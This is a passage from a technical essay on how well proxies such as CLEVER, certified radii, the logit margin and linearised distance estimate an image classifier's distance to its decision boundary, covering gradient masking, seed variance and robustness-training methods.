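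CLEVER's average was between 53% and 57% of the exact average in all six rows. These averages don't show whether the ratio was equally stable for individual images, because overestimates for some images may cancel underestimates for others. If it were, CLEVER would rank the images almost perfectly, and a fixed correction would give their distances. The averages also don't show how often CLEVER exceeded the exact distance, which a true lower bound would never do.

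CLEVER's l2 estimates were too low on average for the two-layer network. Reluplex did not supply exact l2 distances for comparison, but a slower certificate, which solves an optimisation problem at every layer, gave average radii of 0.56, 0.92 and 1.34 for the three target classes. CLEVER's averages were 0.46, 0.84 and 1.32. The certified radii are proven lower bounds on the true distances, so CLEVER underestimated the average distance by at least 18%, 8% and 2%, and probably by more.

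### What a certified radius measures besides the boundary

Fast-Lin's radii are too small because of how it treats ReLUs. For the input y of each ReLU, it computes a range from l to u that holds for every perturbation within the budget. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is linear over it, and no approximation is necessary. Otherwise, Fast-Lin replaces the ReLU with two parallel lines:

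u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

For a ReLU whose input y ranges from −1 to 1, Fast-Lin bounds the output between the lines y/2 and (y + 1)/2, which are 0.5 apart. The next layer's ranges must cover every value between these lines, so they are wider than necessary, and the excess can grow from layer to layer. Increasing the perturbation budget has a similar effect, because more ReLUs then have input ranges that include zero. Fast-Lin uses binary search to find the largest budget at which the predicted class still scores highest in the worst case the lines allow.

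Two inputs at the same distance from the boundary can therefore have different certified radii. Take a network with a single input x and a score difference of

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This equals 1 − x for every x, so the boundary is at x = 1, and the inputs 0 and 2 are both at distance 1 from it.

- *At x = 2*, perturbations smaller than 1 keep x positive. Both ReLUs are linear over this range, so the bounds are exact and the certified radius is 1.
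- *At x = 0*, a budget of r gives both ReLUs a range from −r to r. The lines allow ReLU(x) to be as large as (x + r)/2 and ReLU(−x) to be as small as −x/2. The lower bound on f is then 1 − x − r/2. At x = r this is 1 − 3r/2, which is positive only for r below 2/3, so the certified radius is 0.67.

The logit margin equals the true distance, 1, at both inputs. Comparing it with the certified radius would wrongly suggest that it was 50% too large at x = 0. A complete verifier would avoid this error by treating positive and negative values of x as separate cases, since f has no approximation error in either. One split is enough here, but a large network can need far more splits than the time limit allows.

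The same problem appears in Weng and colleagues' results for larger networks, where exact distances are unavailable. The table gives average l-infinity distances to the boundary with a random target class. Fast-Lip, another of their certificates, divides the score difference by a proven bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Fast-Lip (certified) | Fast-Lin (certified) | CLEVER | Attack |
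|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0708 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.0717 | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 2,048 units each | 0.00030 | 0.0017 | 0.0147 | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, 2,048 units each | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | 0.0131 | 0.0187 |

From the two-layer to the four-layer MNIST network, the average Fast-Lin radius fell by 73%, while the attack distance hardly changed and CLEVER rose by 12%. CLEVER therefore went from 2.3 to 9.6 times the Fast-Lin radius, which makes it seem much less accurate on the deeper network, but only from 55% to 61% of the attack distance. The true average distance for the four-layer network could be anywhere between the Fast-Lin radius of 0.008 and the attack distance of 0.130. Attacks came close to the exact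 distances on smaller networks, so looser bounds are the more likely reason for most of the fall in the Fast-Lin radius.

Fast-Lip and CLEVER use the same formula and differ only in how they obtain the Lipschitz constant, so the gap between them shows how much the guarantee reduces the radius. CLEVER estimates the constant from sampled gradients. Fast-Lip finds the largest possible size of each gradient entry separately, then combines these maxima as if one input could reach them all. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) when one ReLU is off and (1, 3) when it is on. The l1 norm is 4 in both cases, but the separate maxima are both 3, so the bound is 6 and the radius is a third smaller than necessary. CLEVER's average radius was 2.8 times Fast-Lip's on the two-layer MNIST network in the table, 30 times on the four-layer network, and more than 100 times on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

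It can also be hard to tell why training changes the certified radius. Adversarial training raised the average Fast-Lin radius from 0.022 to 0.173 on a three-layer MNIST network and from 0.008 to 0.112 on a four-layer one. These increases, about 8-fold and 14-fold, are well above the 4.2-fold increase that Carlini and colleagues measured with exact distances on their smaller network. The boundary may have moved further in the larger networks, but adversarial training may also have made them easier to bound.

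Defensive distillation, an older training method, raised the average radius on the three-layer network from 0.022 to 0.038, although Carlini and Wagner had broken this defence in 2016. Both radii are far below the undefended network's average attack distance of 0.148, so tighter bounds alone could explain the increase.

### Time limits and sampled bounds

Complete verifiers avoid this looseness only on the queries they finish. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that incomplete verifiers fail to verify a larger share of robust inputs as the network gets deeper or ε increases. They warn that results from incomplete verifiers can make the less robust of two networks look more robust.

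*FocusBranch* (2026) proved a smaller share of cases as the budget grew. The method verifies robustness in the l0 norm, which counts the number of changed pixels, and most queries had a 30-minute limit. It verified 99.8% of the candidate cases at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. If an analyst records the largest proven budget as each image's radius, some images will have smaller radii only because the verifier ran out of time at the next budget.

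A verifier can report larger radii if its guarantee is probabilistic rather than certain. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces the proven range of each hidden unit with a narrower range estimated from random inputs in the perturbation region, then uses these ranges to set the linear bounds on each ReLU. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the resulting radii were up to 3.62 times those of standard verifiers, with a stated confidence of at least 99%.

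The confidence comes from a statistical result Wilks published in 1942. Suppose we want an upper limit that at most 1% of random inputs exceed. The chance that n samples all miss the top 1% of values is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 459. The largest of 459 samples is therefore such a limit with 99% confidence. Wilks's result doesn't show how far the remaining inputs may exceed the limit, so Marzari and colleagues bound that excess using extreme value theory, as CLEVER does.

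The factor of 3.62 does not measure how loose the standard verifiers were. A range estimated from samples can never be wider than the true range and is usually narrower, so the resulting radius can exceed the boundary distance if a rare input changes the label. Marzari and colleagues present their radii as additional information for cases that formal verifiers cannot settle, not as a replacement for proofs.

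### The logit margin and the linearised distance

The logit margin and the linearised distance have no comparable test against exact distances. Carlini and colleagues tested one attack against exact distances, Marro and Lombardi tested a pool of attacks, and Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER alongside an attack and several certificates. Ngnawé and colleagues instead compared the logit margin with distances found by the FAB attack, and Brau and colleagues also used attacks as the reference for their gradient-based estimates.

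The results on small networks make attack distances more credible as a reference, but Marro and Lombardi did not test FAB, and their networks were much smaller than those in the logit-margin study. Attack errors on particular images, like those Carlini and colleagues found, could also distort the rank correlation.

The closest evidence on the accuracy of the linearised distance comes from tests of DeepFool, an attack whose first step has that length. Marro and Lombardi found that DeepFool gave adequate distances with very few runs of the network, although it was not the strongest attack. But DeepFool corrects its first estimate with further steps, so its final accuracy doesn't show how accurate the first step was.

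A direct test would be possible on small networks with existing tools. Calculating a proxy's AUROC at one value of ε requires only knowing whether each image is robust at that value, not its exact distance. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's complete verifier, BaVerLy, determines this for a set of images. It groups images that activate similar sets of ReLUs and analyses them together from an intermediate layer onwards. If the joint proof succeeds, all the images in the group are robust. If it fails, BaVerLy removes an image that may have caused the failure, checks it separately, and continues with the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this grouping reduced the average time to verify a set of images from 13 hours to 5.

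Computing a rank correlation requires a distance for every image, which takes several queries per image. The method of Elsaleh and colleagues can speed up these queries only when the new region lies inside the old one. A combination of unit states that is impossible in a region is also impossible in any part of it, but may be possible in a larger region. A query at ε = 0.1 can therefore reuse results from a query at 0.2, but not the other way round.

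Bosman and colleagues measured critical epsilon on small MNIST networks, and their results already include a certified radius and a counterexample for most images. Computing both proxies would take only a few more passes through the network per image.

### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

A proxy whose threshold has been well tested on one network may still not work on another network trained in the same way. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed affects certified robustness.

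One study trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with the same settings but different seeds, stopping each when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. It then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per query, and counted the images that the verifier proved robust in l-infinity. It did the same with ten networks trained to recognise frost in images of Mars's surface, which reached 84% accuracy.

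| Images | ε | Average share proven robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, about 500 times smaller than the spread in their certified robustness at ε = 0.007. Certified robustness differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst networks. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many images a verifier can prove robust.

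The spread is so large partly because many images have certified radii close to 0.007. The average share of proven images falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in ε. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift in the certified radii of only about 0.001. This is a quarter of a grey level, but still about 14% of a radius of 0.007.

The results do not show whether the boundary itself moved by that much, because Le and Cao count only successful proofs. An image counts as a failure whether it has a counterexample or the verifier ran out of time. In Weng and colleagues' tests on small MNIST networks, the average exact distances were at least 0.041, about six times the ε at which the number of proofs for Le and Cao's networks fell by half. The architectures differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the verifier may well have been unable to settle some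 of the failed cases. Running an attack on the same images would show how much of the variation comes from the boundary.

Le and Cao also tested whether a network that does well on 50 of the images does well on the other 50. For MNIST, the correlation between the two halves was at least 0.97 at every ε, so the differences between seeds were consistent across images. For the Mars images, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. They conclude that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new data.

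The evidence from the Mars images is weak, however, because ten networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. The networks may also have differed little in overall robustness, which would make a low correlation between the halves unsurprising. If ten equally robust networks each had an independent 50% chance of a proof on every image, their totals would have a standard deviation of 5 points, close to most of the observed standard deviations.

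Le and Cao compare these spreads with the largest improvements in certified robustness reported by 11 papers, which range from 2.0 to 9.9 points. None of those papers gave a confidence interval. The MNIST spread is clearly larger than all the improvements, and the largest spread on the Mars images is significantly larger than all but one. This is a good reason to train several networks before claiming an improvement, but it does not show that the 11 results are due to chance, because the spread may differ for other networks and other kinds of certificate. For example, LipNeXt, a method from one of the 11 papers, gets its certified radii from a fixed Lipschitz constant, so they do not depend on whether a search finishes within five minutes.

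A change of seed can alter the base rate of non-robust images, and therefore the share of images passing a proxy-based detector that are non-robust. Suppose every image not proven robust counts as non-robust, and the detector flags 95% of the non-robust images and 20% of the robust ones. At ε = 0.007, about 1% of the images that pass would be non-robust on an MNIST network one standard deviation above the average, and about 16% on a network one standard deviation below it.

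The cut-off itself may also stop working, because a cut-off on the logit margin carries over to a new network only if the margins and distances change by the same proportion. If both shrink by 14%, for example, a given margin still corresponds to the same distance. If only the distances shrink, the old cut-off will accept images that are no longer robust. Le and Cao did not record the margins, and Ngnawé and colleagues compared cut-offs between networks that differed in much more than their seed, so neither study shows which of these happens when only the seed changes. Rescaling the logits does not affect the linearised distance, but the error in that estimate can also differ between trained networks.

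## When does a large estimate hide a nearby boundary?

An estimate of the distance to the decision boundary can be large because the boundary is far away, or because something has raised the estimate without moving the boundary. For example, multiplying the logits by a constant greater than one raises the logit margin but leaves the boundary in place. Training can also raise estimates that depend on gradients in this way, and several defences looked robust for this reason until someone tested them with a different attack. An estimate that works on ordinary test images can also fail on images from another source, or on images that an attacker has already altered.

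### Rescaled logits

Rescaling the logits can raise an input's logit margin above a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 3, an input with a margin of 0.5 counts as fragile, but multiplying every logit by ten raises the margin to 5, so the input passes. The rescaling doesn't change the linearised distance, but it does change the gradient of the training loss, which many attacks follow.

Write p_k for the probability that the softmax assigns to class k, and c for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss L is

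∇L = Σ p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_c), summed over all k ≠ c.

Each rival class's probability multiplies its term in the gradient, so the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes and a margin of 12, the rival's probability is about 6 in a million. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the margin to 120 and lowers the probability to about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. That is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the gradient rounds to exactly zero, and an attack that follows it doesn't move the input.

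Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for 100 steps with an l-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made it much more effective without changing the network's predictions.

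Their solution is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For a correctly classified input, it is minus the logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Logits of 10, 8 and 5 give a loss of −2/5, and so do logits of 100, 80 and 50. Across 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, an average of 54.0% of images stayed correctly classified when an improved version of PGD used the cross-entropy loss, but only 48.5% did when it used the new loss. Part of these networks' apparent robustness therefore came from the choice of loss in the attack.

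This loss is part of AutoAttack, which also includes the cross-entropy loss, FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. All but two had lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and 13 were lower by more than 10 percentage points.

### Gradient masking

Rounding is only one cause of gradient masking, in which gradients are small or uninformative even though the boundary is near. Gradients can also be large enough to follow but lead away from the nearest boundary point. In that case, more steps may not help, because the search keeps following the same misleading directions.

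*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) searches a ReLU network's linear cells to avoid relying on the loss gradient. The attack starts from training images of other classes and uses bisection to find a boundary point between each of them and the input. It then picks a random point near the closest boundary point found so far, finds the cell containing it, and solves an optimisation problem to find the closest label-changing point in that cell. On MNIST, it repeats this for up to 500 cells from each of five starting points.

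The table shows results for an MNIST network adversarially trained in l-infinity. The attacks used l2 perturbations on 500 test images, and each entry is the percentage of images that remained correctly classified. The PGD column gives results with 10,000 random starts per image.

| l2 size | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | Cell search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 73.6 |
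| 1.5 | 93.2 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 91.8 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 90.4 | 53.8 | 24.8 | 0.4 |

At an l2 perturbation size of 2.0, between half and nine-tenths of the images appear robust under the older attacks, but the cell search changed the label of almost all of them. An ordinarily trained network was robust on 0.2% of the images at the same size, so adversarial training in l-infinity added little l2 robustness at this distance.

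The experiment doesn't show why following the gradients failed for the other attacks. The gradients must have been of some use, because FAB, which also follows gradients, changed the label of almost every image with perturbations of this size on an MNIST network trained in the same norm. FAB may have done better because it uses logit gradients or because it steps back towards the original image.

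On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack was usually about as good as the cell search, but PGD still sometimes did badly. On a network adversarially trained in l2, PGD with 10,000 starts left 30.2% of images correctly classified at perturbation size 1.25, compared with 11.4% for Carlini–Wagner. PGD had done better than Carlini–Wagner on the MNIST network, so an attack's success on one network doesn't show that it will work on another. The cell search was the most consistent, but it took 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor, while DeepFool took less than a minute.

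Training against a weak attack can produce gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, on ImageNet images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Late in training, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.8% under 100-step PGD. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the input, so training can make the attack fail by making that gradient a poor predictor of the loss farther away. The linearised distance also relies on a gradient at the input, so it can be wrong for the same reason.

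Gradient masking can also make tests of a proxy unreliable. If misleading gradients make both the proxy and the attack distance too large for the same images, the two will agree and the proxy will look accurate. Ngnawé and colleagues assume that an attack with enough computation finds the closest boundary point, and they suggest adding a second attack, such as Carlini–Wagner, when one attack doesn't succeed on enough images.

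### Reweighting images by their estimated distance

Some training methods use an estimate of the distance to decide how much weight each image gets in the loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, or GAIRAT, counts how many PGD steps it takes to change the predicted label of a training image. Images that need fewer steps are probably closer to the boundary, so they get larger weights.

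*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the number of images far from the boundary grows during ordinary adversarial training. These images may then outweigh the few whose classification attacks can still change. The paper's method, GAIRAT, therefore weights all images equally for the first 30 epochs (passes through the training data) before applying its own weights. In the paper's tests, this lowered the error on attacked test images and raised it on attacked training images, which suggests less overfitting.

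Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) later contradicted the reported improvement in robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, they retrained GAIRAT on the CIFAR-10 training images alone and multiplied the logits by ten inside the attack. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031.

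| Training | Ordinary logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.7 | 52.6 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.8 | 68.6 |
| GAIRAT | 53.8 | 43.9 |

GAIRAT's seven-point lead over adversarial training becomes a deficit of about three points if we use each network's lower figure. A stronger version of PGD gave a similar result, with 43.3% for GAIRAT and 46.1% for adversarial training. GAIRAT still provides some robustness, but this test gives no reason to prefer it to adversarial training.

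Here the attack needed larger logits, whereas attacks on the network that Croce and Hein tested needed smaller ones. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger gradients. However, PGD in l-infinity uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a larger gradient matters only if some entries had been rounded to zero.

A change in the gradient's direction is another possible explanation. With logits of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the runner-up contributes 57% of the weight in the loss gradient and the third class 43%. If the logits are ten times as large, the runner-up's share is 95%, so the attack's direction depends almost entirely on the runner-up instead of being a compromise between the two classes. Hitaj and colleagues did not measure which of these effects was responsible.

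Longer attacks had not revealed the problem, and even PGD with 200 very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. Scaling by ten made the attack weaker on the other two networks, so an evaluator who relies on rescaling has to try a range of factors. Hitaj and colleagues tried factors from 0.01 to 100, but they did not run AutoAttack on the network they retrained.

MAIL, a related method, lost its advantage under AutoAttack. It weights images by the difference between the probability of the correct class and the highest other probability. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* (Liu and Chan, 2022) compared it with several other additions to adversarial training, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a budget of about 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images correctly classified under each attack.

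| Added to adversarial training | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| MAIL | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 59.8 | 51.9 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| Effective-margin regularisation | 54.6 | 52.2 |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, MAIL gained two points under PGD but lost five under AutoAttack. Part of the loss may be due to overfitting, because Liu and Chan tested MAIL's network from the last epoch but chose the other networks by their robustness on separate validation images. Even so, testing with PGD alone would have made MAIL look like an improvement.

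Hypersphere embedding, which removes the length of the features and class weights from the logits, has the same problem to a lesser degree. It raised accuracy by 7.5 points under PGD but by only 1.6 under AutoAttack. When Liu and Chan added it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, accuracy rose 1.8 points under PGD but fell 0.7 under AutoAttack.

### Training for a larger margin

Other methods try to enlarge the distance estimate itself. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues proposed a large-margin loss that uses the linearised distance, so training pushes the estimated boundary away from each image. The original experiments could not have included AutoAttack, which did not appear until 2020. A gain in the linearised distance alone wouldn't show how much the true distance grew, because training can increase the estimate more than the true distance.

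Liu and Chan's experiments show how a large estimate can hide a nearby boundary. Their effective margin is the l2 linearised distance for the true class. Effective-margin regularisation (EMR) penalises the squared gradient norm of every logit, which makes the denominator of the linearised distance smaller. They compared EMR with L-Softmax, a loss that encourages a larger gap between the true class and the other classes, on a fully connected MNIST network. They attacked the network using PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.1.

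| Training | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Accuracy under PGD | Average effective margin, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 24.4% | 1.12 |
| L-Softmax | 98.6% | 51.1% | 1.81 |
| L-Softmax, strong weight decay | 17.8% | 17.3% | 3.21 |
| EMR | 97.5% | 87.6% | 2.24 |
| Adversarial | 98.7% | 92.6% | 2.34 |

The network with the largest average margin was trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) so strong that it classified less than a fifth of the images correctly, with or without an attack. The averages seem to cover only correctly classified images, so a network can get a high average by misclassifying the difficult ones. An average distance is therefore hard to interpret without the network's accuracy.

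EMR's average margin was 4.41 on the training images, almost twice its value on the test images. The penalty acts on the gradients at the training images, so it can make the scores unusually flat there but not elsewhere. A distance estimate calibrated on the training images of such a network may therefore be too large for new images.

The wide residual network gained 1.9 points under AutoAttack when Liu and Chan added EMR to adversarial training, and 0.5 points when they added it to TRADES. These gains are much smaller than the jump from 24.4% to 87.6% on the MNIST network, which had no adversarial training and was tested only against PGD. L-Softmax made no difference on networks that already had adversarial training.

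MMA and DyART both search for the boundary during training and then try to move it away from the training images. Ding and colleagues' MMA uses PGD to push each image across the boundary and records how far it had to move. Xu and colleagues' DyART uses FAB to find the closest boundary point. According to Liu and Chan, MMA does worse than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. DyART's network has one of the highest robust accuracies in the set that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, so weak attacks don't account for most of its robustness. The networks in that set also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from DyART's objective.

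These are also the two networks whose logit margins ranked CIFAR-10 images worst, although nobody has shown that the training methods caused this. The methods could have done so by rewarding a larger distance to the boundary without requiring the logits to fall at a similar rate on the way there, so that two equally distant images could have very different margins. To test this directly, one could train networks that differ only in whether they use the distance-enlarging objective.

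### Why a small gradient can mean two things

With two classes, the loss gradient is the wrong class's probability times the gradient of the difference between the wrong class's score and the correct class's. The loss gradient can be small because this difference changes slowly, in which case the boundary is likely to be far away, or because the network is very confident, even if the difference changes quickly.

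Suppose one image has a margin of 1 and its score difference has a gradient norm of 10. Its loss gradient has a norm of 2.7 and its linearised distance is 0.1. A second image has a margin of 15, and its score difference has a gradient norm of 10,000. Its loss gradient has a norm of only 0.003, almost 900 times smaller than the first image's, but its linearised distance is 0.0015, so its estimated boundary is 67 times closer.

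Measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues appear to include a real example. After ten steps of PGD, an ordinary ResNet-50 still correctly classified only about 25 of 10,000 ImageNet images. The l1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 for those images and 3,021 for the rest. AutoAttack left no image correctly classified, so the images with tiny gradients were not robust. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the norm averaged 11.8 on the images that withstood PGD, almost 400 times the ordinary model's 0.03.

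The tiny gradients fit the explanation that high confidence kept PGD from finding the boundary, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not investigate this. On an ordinary Swin transformer, PGD also failed on some images whose gradient norms averaged 546, and AutoAttack succeeded on those too. PGD can therefore fail for reasons other than a small gradient.

Training for small gradients can nevertheless produce real robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on only unperturbed images, with a penalty on the l1 norm of the loss gradient, which is the dual norm for l-infinity perturbations. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it classified 51.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and none for ordinary training. Training with the penalty took five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training.

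How well the method works depends on the network's activation functions. On ResNet-50, the penalty gave a robust accuracy of 30.0% with GeLU, a smooth activation, but only 6.8% with ReLU. With ReLU, accuracy on unperturbed images also fell to just 16.9%. Adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of about 32% with either activation. A ReLU network's gradient jumps at the edges of its cells, so the penalty isn't smooth and training can't steadily reduce it.

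To check for masking, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several further tests on the Swin transformer with the gradient penalty:

| Test | Result | Warning sign of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Larger perturbations | Accuracy falls smoothly to zero | Accuracy stays well above zero |
| 200 steps instead of 100 for AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 0.02% more successes | Many more successes |
| Further losses and an untargeted FAB attack | 0.08% more successes | Many more successes |
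| Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network | 63.6% correct, compared with 54% for PGD on the network itself | Fewer correct than under PGD on the network itself |

Perturbations computed on another network should normally be less effective than ones computed on the target. If they are more effective, the target's gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which can succeed even when gradients carry no information.

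Each of the following tests can expose masking, but none can rule it out. GAIRAT's accuracy hardly changed when the number of PGD steps increased, but rescaling the logits lowered it by ten points. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack isn't decisive either, since it was about seven points for both the gradient penalty and adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 network.

Even without masking, networks with equal gradients can differ in robustness. The average l2 norm of the loss gradient at unperturbed images was 0.31 for both the transformer trained with the gradient penalty and the one trained adversarially. The curvature there was also almost the same, but their robust accuracies differed by more than four points. Along the direction of an attack, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the network trained with the penalty.

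Optimising how a gradient looks can also fail to make a network robust. Robust networks tend to have gradients that resemble the edges in an image, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained networks to have such gradients. When they compared only the gradient's absolute values with the edges, the similarity reached 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, but accuracy under the PGD attack was just 2.8%. The gradients satisfied this comparison by matching the edges in size, but their signs flipped rapidly from place to place. When the comparison included the signs, similarity was lower, at 0.74, but accuracy under the same attack was 25.5%.

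### Shifted data and perturbed inputs

A cut-off on the logit margin relies on the relationship between margin and distance in a particular set of images. Suppose that on those images the margin falls by about 0.4 for every 1/255 moved towards the boundary, so a margin of 3.2 corresponds to a distance of 8/255. If the margin falls twice as fast on images from a different camera, the same margin corresponds to 4/255, and the detector passes images it should flag. If it falls more slowly, the detector raises more false alarms.

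The linearised distance partly allows for such a change because it uses the gradient at the new image, but its error may also differ there. A learned predictor has the further weakness that it may receive features unlike any in its training set. Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency only on test images that resembled the training images and left other inputs to future research, so their results do not show the size or usual direction of the error on shifted data.

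Distance can also be the wrong measure for unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes must assign a photograph of a house number to one of them. If that photograph is far from the boundary, the network will give the same wrong answer even when the photograph changes slightly.

If an attacker flips an image's label with a change of size ε, undoing the change restores the original label, so the altered image is at most ε from the boundary. The exact distance would therefore show that every such image is non-robust at ε, but the logit margin may not. The attacker can choose a direction in which the margin shifts quickly toward the wrong class and continue past the boundary. The altered image can then have a much larger margin than an ordinary image at the same distance.

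This is consistent with Kalita and Singh's finding that attacked images tended to have higher confidence than clean ones. A detector calibrated on clean images can therefore rate an altered image among the safest. If the attacker uses a larger perturbation than the detector's ε, even the exact distance may exceed the cut-off, because the image can lie further inside the wrong class.

### Neural collapse

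Long training might also make the logit margin less informative through neural collapse, in which each class's features gather around a single point, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse in 2020 and found that the class weights also become equally spaced.

Although equal spacing makes the logit margin exactly proportional to the distance in feature space, a complete collapse would give every image the same margin. The margin then couldn't rank the images, and any cut-off would pass all of them or flag all of them. Measuring the rank correlation at intervals during a long training run would show whether the ranking gets worse as the features collapse.
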